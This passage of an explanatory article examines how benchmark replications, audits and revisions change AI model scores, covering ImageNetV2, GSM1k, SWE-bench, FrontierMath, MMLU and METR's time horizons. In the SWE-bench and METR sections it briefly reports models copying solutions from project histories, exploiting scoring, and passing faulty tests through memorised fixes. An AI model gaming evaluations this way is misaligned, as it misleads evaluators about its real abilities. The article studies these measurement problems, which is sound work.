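| MatchedFrequency | Images with the same spread of selection frequencies as the original class | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
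| Threshold0.7 | Images that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten images per class that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The original images averaged 0.71. The figures in the previous section come from MatchedFrequency, the closest of the three to the original.

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last, which is about the range of scores among the neural networks developed after AlexNet. An evaluator could report that the models had got worse, stayed nearly the same or improved, depending on the rule used to select images, which few readers of a benchmark paper would notice. Recht and colleagues say they could have built an even harder set from correct images that more than half of the workers had selected.

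They took this as further evidence of a distribution gap, and concluded that the models could not cope with images slightly harder than the originals. But by their own measurements, the images in the MatchedFrequency set were at least as easy to recognise as the originals (0.73 against 0.71), so it remained unclear why the models still lost almost 12 points on them.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

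Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching itself had made the new images harder. Researchers match groups to compare them fairly. To repeat a drug trial for a disease linked to age, for example, they would choose patients whose ages resembled those in the first trial. But a patient's age is known exactly, whereas the votes of ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select an image.

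Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem using two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. To find coins in pile B that match pile A, someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads every time. About one in a thousand will do so by luck. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, so studying those flips further can't reveal the difference. New flips would reveal it quickly, because the chosen coins would land heads only about half the time.

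Something similar happens with photographs. Suppose eight out of ten workers select each of two images, one from the original ImageNet and one a new candidate from Flickr. The ImageNet image passed a quality check years earlier, so most people would probably select it. The candidate comes from an unfiltered pool in which many images are unclear, so some of its eight votes are more likely to be due to luck. Each measurement is unbiased, but the candidates that match ImageNet images in votes are, on average, harder to classify than their votes suggest.

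Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model to show how large the effect can be. In this model, s is an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. They assume that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution for the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans towards higher values, for ImageNet. Beta distributions are a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1.

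Now n workers look at each candidate and k of them select it. To match ImageNet, the researcher accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to how common k votes are among ImageNet images, divided by how common they are among candidates. For these two distributions, the ratio is proportional to k + α. An image with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so its chance of being accepted is proportional to ns + α. If the researcher knew s exactly, the chance would be proportional to s alone. The extra α favours images with low s, and the accepted images end up as a mixture:

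[n / (n + α + β)] · Beta(α + 1, β) + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] · Beta(α, β)

The first part has the ImageNet distribution the researcher wanted, and the second is the unfiltered Flickr pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the pool contributes 4/14 of the mixture, or 29%. The accepted images then have an average measured frequency of 0.60, the same as ImageNet's, but their average true frequency is only 0.57. With 40 workers the pool's share falls to 9%, and it approaches zero as the number of workers grows.

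### The remeasurement

To find out whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes on all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set. They mixed the two sets of images in the same grids and showed each image to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images had previously led by two points and now trailed by about four and a half, as expected from the argument about luck.

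Both averages are well above those from 2019, which suggests that the two experiments differed somewhat. Engstrom and colleagues had paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. These changes should affect both sets of images about equally, because the workers didn't know which set each image came from. Engstrom and colleagues also checked the 2019 votes and found that the bias was already present there. When they used only five workers per image for the matching instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched with some of the votes and measured with the rest, the chosen images' average fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

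They then estimated how the models would have scored on ImageNetV2 if its images had had the same true selection frequencies as the originals. The average gap was initially 11.7 points. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced it to 5.7, but this correction is too small because even 40 votes leave some noise. They next used the jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias by recalculating the result with one worker left out at a time, and this reduced the gap to 4.6. Finally, they fitted curves to the true frequencies and to the models' accuracy at each frequency, which gave a gap of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

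The last figure depends on the choice of curves, though Engstrom and colleagues found that it changed little when they made the curves more or less flexible. Since all three methods broadly agree, at least half of the drop probably came from the matching.

### What is left of the ImageNet result

The correction supports the first study's conclusion that most of the drop came from the data and not from adaptivity, since harder images are a distribution gap. But it changes what the result shows about the models. Recht and colleagues had presented the drop as a failure to generalize even to a careful copy of the test set. If ImageNetV2 is harder than they intended, the models' accuracy would have fallen by perhaps four points instead of twelve on a more faithful copy.

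The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. The slope is 1.01 on the adjusted scores, with a margin of 0.09, down from 1.13 in the same analysis before the adjustment. The adjusted scores still don't show the diminishing returns that growing adaptivity would produce. But there is no longer good evidence that a one-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one.

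Adaptivity that affects all models equally could still account for the remaining 3.6 points or so, but no more than that unless the new images are easier than the old in some other way that hides a larger effect. Engstrom and colleagues also suggest other explanations. One is noise that their model leaves out, because some workers tick more boxes than others whatever the picture. Another is that the original images have passed two checks, one when ImageNet was made and one in the replication, while the new images have passed only the second. If workers' standards changed in between, the old images would have an advantage.

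None of this explains the CIFAR-10 result, because Recht and colleagues matched those images by search term, which they knew exactly, and did not use selection frequencies. The three selection rules also still strongly affect accuracy, and if anything the remeasurement confirms how sensitive accuracy is to selection frequency.

A more recent explanation concerns ImageNet's scoring, which accepts only one label per photograph even though many photographs show several objects. A model that answers "desk" for a picture of a desk and a computer is marked wrong if the official label is "computer". In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used more complete labels for both test sets and found that about 48% of the ImageNetV2 images had more than one valid label, against 16% of the originals. They then rescored 315 models.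 Under the usual rule, the models scored roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and it was less than one point for 78 of the models.

This probably overstates the role of multiple labels. The more complete labels for the two sets came from different projects, and if the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted labels more readily, a model would have more correct answers available on the new images than on the old. An earlier study by Shankar and others, which labelled 1,000 images from each set by hand, found a much smaller difference, with several valid labels for 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the old. Anzaku and colleagues attribute the disagreement to sampling and to a possible difference in the version of ImageNetV2, but different labelling standards seem at least as likely.

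They also tried a stricter score that measures whether a model ranks all of an image's valid labels near the top, and that gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels. The gap shrank to between 0 and 6. Equal weighting accounts for part of that reduction, because it removes the effect of one set having more multi-label images. Even among images with the same number of labels, the models usually scored somewhat lower on ImageNetV2, so multiple labels do not explain the whole gap.

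This explanation and the previous one may overlap, so adding their effects together does not show that they account for the whole drop in accuracy. A cluttered photograph may both receive fewer votes and have several valid labels, in which case the two corrections partly remove the same points.

### Rebuilt language benchmarks

The closest equivalent for language is a replication of SQuAD, a reading test from 2016 in which a model answers questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues drew 48 new articles from the original list of 10,000 and used the text as it stood in 2016. They hired workers to write questions using the original interface and instructions. They then ran more than 100 models from the public ranking exactly as the developers had submitted them.

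This time the scores hardly changed. The average difference was 1.5 points in F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The slope was 0.92. A slope below 1 would be expected from adaptivity, but the points lay close to a straight line, and the newest models' scores showed no sign of levelling off.

Miller and colleagues also applied the same procedure to other sources. The models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores on the same questions fell by at most 3.0 points. Because only the source text had changed, the models' drops are clear evidence of a distribution gap. They also show that the small difference on Wikipedia was not due to an insensitive test.

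SQuAD may have been easier to rebuild than ImageNet because its makers had workers write questions about a passage, instead of selecting candidates from a large pool by a noisy measure of quality. This made it less likely that items were included only because noise had raised their scores. Miller and colleagues also had much of the original code, which may have helped.

Results like these have made researchers less worried about reusing test sets. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) summarize the image replications as finding that absolute accuracy changed but relative progress stayed largely the same. They also cite a study of more than 100 contests on the competition site Kaggle that found little severe overfitting. One popular explanation is that developers react mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, so they learn little about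 the particular test items from their other attempts. Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection can weaken when a benchmark reports many criteria, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. They leave open how often this affects ordinary development. The reassuring evidence comes mostly from benchmarks with a single headline score, so it may not extend to the rankings on many criteria now common for language models.

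A language model's training data may include the test itself, a problem that the image studies barely had to consider. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of this overlap by rebuilding GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human writers produced 2,108 new problems without help from any language model. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers, matched the new set to GSM8k on the number of steps and the size of the answers, and kept 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k.

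The largest drops were about 8 points, but the pattern differed from ImageNet's. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems in almost every size and version, while the leading models of the time, including the main GPT, Claude and Gemini models, scored about the same on both sets. A harder test should have lowered most models' scores, and human volunteers solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes (an average of 4.36 against 4.07). This suggests that the uneven drops came from the models themselves rather than from harder problems. Zhang and colleagues also found that models which assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if some models had partly memorized those problems.

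Even the affected models had learned more than the answers to the original test. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations more directly by testing models that are older than the benchmark. These models cannot have seen its items, so any drop in their scores must come from the new data or from chance. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between two such models' scores on the old and new test sets. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, made this check a formal requirement when they rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They also required the new questions to be similar in meaning to the old ones, and hard for both people and a trained classifier to distinguish from them. The older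 models scored about the same on both sets, but some of the 20 more recent models scored up to 16 points higher on the published questions.

The inflation is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For two of the three older models, the comparison had a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so it could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues also recommend revising the new questions until they pass all the tests. If an evaluator keeps reusing the same tests, a set that passes after many attempts may have passed partly by luck.

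They had to leave out the other part of TruthfulQA. Its makers had filtered that part by discarding questions that a particular version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the filtering.

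## Correcting, filtering and replacing the items of a published benchmark

Benchmark makers more often revise a published test set than rebuild it. They correct wrong answers, drop unclear questions or recommend a successor. The same models' scores can then change by many points, and the revised benchmark often keeps its old name. SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, has changed most visibly. OpenAI filtered it in 2024, abandoned the filtered version for a successor in February 2026, and withdrew its support for that successor five months later.

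### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task pairs an issue (a user's report of a problem) from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that fixed it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the pull request, and must write its own fix.

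Two sets of tests then grade that change, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes before and after the original fix, and checks that the rest of the program still works. The model sees neither set and gets credit only if its change passes both.

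The tests determine whether a solution is marked correct, but programmers wrote many of them to check one particular fix, so they can reject other correct fixes. Some issues were also too vague to have a single reasonable solution, and some tests failed only because of the computer's setup. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three working independently on each. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the resulting set of 500 tasks as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software problems.

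This kind of filtering removes unfair failures, but it probably also makes the test easier, because clearly described tasks with fair tests are likely to be simpler than average in other ways too. In the ImageNet replication, models likewise scored higher on photographs that more workers had selected. A higher score on Verified than on the original SWE-bench would therefore reflect both a correction and a distribution gap.

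### Narrow and wide tests

Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

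In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task was to make the diagrams produced by Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show type hints, which are programmers' notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails before the tests check what its code does.

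In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The SWE-bench task describes only the last issue, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed it correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had miscellaneous faults.

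The 82 faulty tasks (59.4% of 138) make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best reported result. Scores would then have risen more slowly even if the models were improving as fast as before.

However, 83.6% is not a hard limit, because models do pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Suppose a model scores 80%, passing 400 tasks, and 31 of those are faulty. It has then solved 369 of the 418 fair tasks, or 88%, so its published score understates its performance on them. It also has 49 fair tasks left to solve, rather than the 18 found by subtracting 400 from 418.

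### What the models had already seen

Contamination is the most likely explanation for some of those 31 passes. One task, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter at about that version. A human programmer might also know this, but here it revealed what the hidden tests would check.

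OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, a second model checked that its questions didn't reveal too much. The results are good evidence that all three developers' training data included some of the tasks, but they don't show how many points this added to any model's score.

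Contamination matters most on tasks with faulty tests. A model that remembers the fix for an easy, fair task gains little, because it would probably have passed anyway. But when a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, remembering the name may be almost the only way to pass. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting the score.

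### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement on each, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

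Many of the faults were the familiar ones of overly strict tests and descriptions that omitted what the tests required. Some descriptions were misleading. Other tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

With 30% of the tasks broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests probably account for some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Repairing the tasks would therefore lower some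 scores as well as raise others.

Two outside audits broadly agree with OpenAI's. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* examined the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it seems to leave out tasks that are too easy to pass. According to Noqta (2026), the company Datacurve sampled 30 tasks and found that about a third of the models' attempts had received the wrong grade. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, so its result deserves some caution.

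The audits weaken claims about absolute scores more than the claim that models improved. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if every broken task had gone from a fail to a pass, that would explain only about 30 points of the 57-point gain. The other 27 or so must come from tasks with no known fault, although copying could have raised scores on those tasks too.

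### FrontierMath version 2

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a second version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

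| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

FrontierMath had more errors than Epoch AI expected. Epoch initially estimated, after second reviewers checked a random sample, that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed a conservative error rate of 10%, when Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and concluded that about a fifth of the problems were probably beyond the models of the day. In May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

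These figures may not all count the same thing, since a correction can fix a non-fatal error. Still, the early estimate was probably far too low. It came from a random sample, which makes an audit representative but doesn't help reviewers recognise errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days, so a second reviewer could easily have missed a subtle mistake.

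GPT-5 Pro, the one model with a clear result on both versions of Tier 4, scored higher on the new version. It solved six of the 48 unpublished problems (13%) on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and eight of 41 (19.5%) on the new one, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* on LLM Reference, a website that reproduces Epoch's results. Removing seven problems it had failed would alone raise its score from 13% to 15%. The rest of the increase comes from two more solved problems, which could be chance. In two runs on the old version, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each time, but not the same six.

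A much larger change, from 35% to 73%, has been attributed to GPT-5.5. The 35% matches the score at launch given in gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, 35.4% (17 of 48 problems). The 73% would be 30 of 41, but LLM Reference has no score for GPT-5.5 on the new version, so that figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

Corrections alone cannot quite explain such a rise. Epoch removed seven problems and corrected at most 12 of the remaining 41, leaving at least 29 unchanged. The corrections would raise the score most if all 17 of the model's original successes were among the unchanged problems and it then solved all 12 corrected ones. Its score would then be 29 of 41, or 71%, which is one problem short of its new score.

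This extreme case is also unlikely, because the model would have had to solve every corrected problem but only 59% of the unchanged ones. If it solved both kinds at the same rate, it would score about 59% overall. On these assumptions, the corrections could account for a rise from 35% to about 59%, and the last six problems would need another explanation, such as more computing effort or luck. Luck alone seems a poor explanation for a change this large. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 on the old version together solved only 38% of the problems.

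LLM Reference's table mixes scores from two versions of the benchmark. It lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6% on the old version, just above Kimi K3 at 39.0% on the new one. By the same reasoning as before, GPT-5.5 Pro could score as much as 76% on the new version, so its place in the table means very little.

By late September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had solved all 41 problems. This supports the corrected answers, because a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer to a research problem as the key by chance. OpenAI had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which weakens this evidence somewhat. But Claude Opus 5.5, from a company without that access, scored 95%.

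### Wrong answers in MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that nearly every language model developer has used. In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for errors in its answer key by comparing the answers of 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the results.

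On 69 of 5,406 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that neither the models nor the key had given.

One question is about how US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) change when someone buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount as it lowers net exports.

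A model that answered every item correctly would lose only 1.2 points because of the 63 errors. That is small for a model scoring 60%, but it can exceed the difference between two models scoring above 90%.

Unanimous disagreement was a reliable sign of an error here, but it missed most errors. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review of MMLU, had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison. All 12 models' answers differed from the original key on only 34 of those, so the method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. Yue and Vance found 29 wrong keys in questions the earlier review hadn't covered. If their method misses errors at the same rate there, more than 40 others remain undetected.

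### What an audit of failures misses

A grading error can work in either direction. A correct answer may count as wrong, as with the Pylint task, or a wrong answer may count as right, as when weak tests accept an incomplete fix. If u is the share of items with the first kind of error for a given model, and v the share with the second,

corrected score = published score + u − v

An auditor who checks only the items a model failed can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but not wrong answers that were marked correct, so the correction can only raise the score. Suppose a model scores 80%, but its correct answers were marked wrong on 5% of all items and its wrong answers were marked correct on 4%. Fixing both kinds of error gives a score of 81%, while auditing only the failures gives 85%.

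OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only the tasks that o3 did not solve every time. The tests for the other 362 tasks accept at least one solution, since o3 passed them, but nobody rechecked whether they also accept bad ones. OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the audited tasks were faulty therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The known faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher.

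Auditing only the items that one model failed can also distort a ranking. Suppose faulty items lower two models' scores by ten points each, but only half of those items are the same for both models. If the auditor examines only the first model's failures and repairs the faulty items among them, the first model gains ten points and the second gains five. Auditing every item that either model failed would avoid this bias but would still miss v.

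To find errors of both kinds, an auditor needs to check some items that models pass. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, did this by having people check 100 randomly selected questions per subject. It estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, including unclear wording. A model that agrees with a wrong key may have memorised it, so these cases deserve particular attention.

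*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, ran a more targeted audit with a control group. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer key for 612 questions without knowing how any model had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every question Claude flagged.

| Questions | Number checked | Faults confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 13% |
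| All twelve models are wrong | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| All twelve models are right (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The table supports starting with the questions models miss, since most of the errors seem to be there. The other questions could still contain errors, because finding none in 60 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The auditor was also a language model, so if all twelve models agreed with a wrong answer in the key, the auditor may well have agreed with it too.

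Removing the 125 faulty questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. Some increase was inevitable, because more than half of the removed questions were ones every model had failed. The models' ranking didn't change, except that two models that had been tied now differed by 0.3 points.

When three models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is much weaker evidence of an error in the key than agreement among three independent experts would be, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a test with questions about images. When two of them got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Randomly re-pairing the questions reduced this rate to about 27%.

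This is a bigger problem on harder tests. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious questions by hand from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found independent evidence of a wrong answer key for only one. Yue and Vance's perfect record is probably partly because MMLU is fairly easy for current models. When models know a subject well, the answer they agree on is usually right, but on questions at the limit of their knowledge it may be a shared misconception.

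Some audits don't need models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) draws on Taiwanese examinations that often reuse questions, so it compared the official keys for 31,312 groups of duplicates and found a real conflict in only two. The check treats easy and hard questions alike, but it can't detect a mistake that examiners repeated each time they used the question.

Estimated error rates also depend on how reviewers settle disagreements. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that reviewers disputed 29% of the answers they checked in that benchmark of expert-level questions. The benchmark's makers then reviewed a similar subset and reported an error rate of 18%. Counting a question as faulty when a single expert objects gives a higher rate than requiring several to agree, and neither rule is obviously right when the experts are unsure.

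### When old and new scores can be compared

The safest way to compare two models is to use their results on the same version of the benchmark. Whether this requires running the models again depends on what changed. If only the answer key or the grading program was wrong, an evaluator can regrade the stored answers. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key says "4". If a revision only removes items, the evaluator can recalculate the old scores from the stored results for the remaining questions. But if the wording of a question has changed, the models have to be run on the new wording, because the stored answers respond to a different question.

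Epoch AI used both approaches in January 2026, when it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch regraded the stored answers to it. The other had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch reran the models on it, but only those that had scored above 10%. Skipping the weaker models saved effort and could have left each of their scores too low by at most one problem, or about two points.

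If nobody can rerun an old model, an evaluator can still bound its new score, as with GPT-5.5. The lower bound is the model's score if it fails every corrected item, and the upper bound is its score if it solves every one. If the upper bound is below a newer model's score, the newer model still ranks higher after the revision. On Tier 4, where 12 of 41 problems were corrected, the bounds are 29 percentage points apart even when the results on every unchanged problem are known, so this method can confirm only large differences.

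Scores are comparable only if the rest of the setup also matches. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath but reran only some recent, high-performing models. Its version of SWE-bench Verified uses 484 of the 500 tasks, which matters little, since a model that scores 80% on the 484 would score between 77.4% and 80.6% on all 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also notes a significant upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the software through which a model reads and edits code. The upgrade could affect scores much more, and there is no comparable bound on its effect.

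A trend line that joins two versions of a benchmark can show progress where there was none. GPT-5 Pro's scores of 13% and 19.5% would look like a 50% relative improvement, even though the model is the same. Moving from Verified to Pro can make models seem to have got worse, because the best scores fell from about 80% to far lower figures on harder tasks. Recalculating the scores can't put these two benchmarks on one scale, since their tasks differ. Putting them on one scale requires results from the same models on both and a statistical method for linking them. The evaluation group METR faced the same problem when it revised its task suite.

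## Changing the mix of tasks, and linking old scores to new ones

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, introduced a revised set of tasks and new estimates for 14 models. The measure had grown about 4.6-fold a year since 2023 on the old tasks and about 6.9-fold a year on the new ones, although both figures were based on mostly the same models.

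### The 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Skilled people attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. If there are no usable times, an expert estimates the length instead. An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. h describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the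 rest.

Horizons from two test suites are both measured in human time, but they are directly comparable only if tasks that take people equally long are also equally hard for AI. If the ten-minute tasks in a new suite are harder for AI than those in the old one, a model's horizon will fall even though the model has not changed.

### From 170 tasks to 228

METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73. It also edited 53 of those it kept, changing the definition for 27, the human time for 13, and both for 13. Most of the edits and removals dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

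The table shows the seven models for which METR listed both estimates, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
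| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The seven models are in the same order on both suites, and only GPT-4 1106 has a new estimate outside its old interval. The ratios between models changed much more. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 34 times GPT-4 1106's on the old suite to 89 times on the new one. The growth trend depends on these ratios, so it can change a lot even when most individual estimates stay within their margins of error.

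### Why recent growth looked faster

On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress because the doubling time is 20% shorter, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. Over two years, this means 48-fold growth instead of 21-fold.

The doubling time for the whole period from 2019 to 2025 stayed at about 196 days. But METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it reused their old estimates. These three models are much older than the rest and strongly influence the slope of the fitted line. The stable figure is therefore weak evidence that the long-run trend doesn't depend on the choice of tasks.

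METR had no rigid criteria for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks their distribution of difficulty is probably slightly different from that of the old ones. It considered the new suite better overall and thought this justified a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". So part of the apparent acceleration comes from the difference between the old and new task distributions.

Changing the mix of tasks can make the measured trend faster because different tasks determine the horizons of old and new models. GPT-4's estimate depends mostly on tasks that take a few minutes, and GPT-5's on tasks that take a few hours. Suppose the revised short tasks are unusually hard for AI given their length and lower an early model's horizon by 40%, while the revised long tasks are unusually easy and raise a late model's horizon by 30%. The measured growth factor between the two models would then be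 about 2.2 times as large (1.3 / 0.6 ≈ 2.2).

The early estimates may also be unusually sensitive to small changes in results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and let difficulty for AI vary more flexibly with human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model's success rate is almost flat over that range, so a slight change in its results can move the point where the curve crosses 50% by many minutes. Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in this range, which probably helps explain why their estimates fell so far. Because difficulty changes so little over this range, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is also a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

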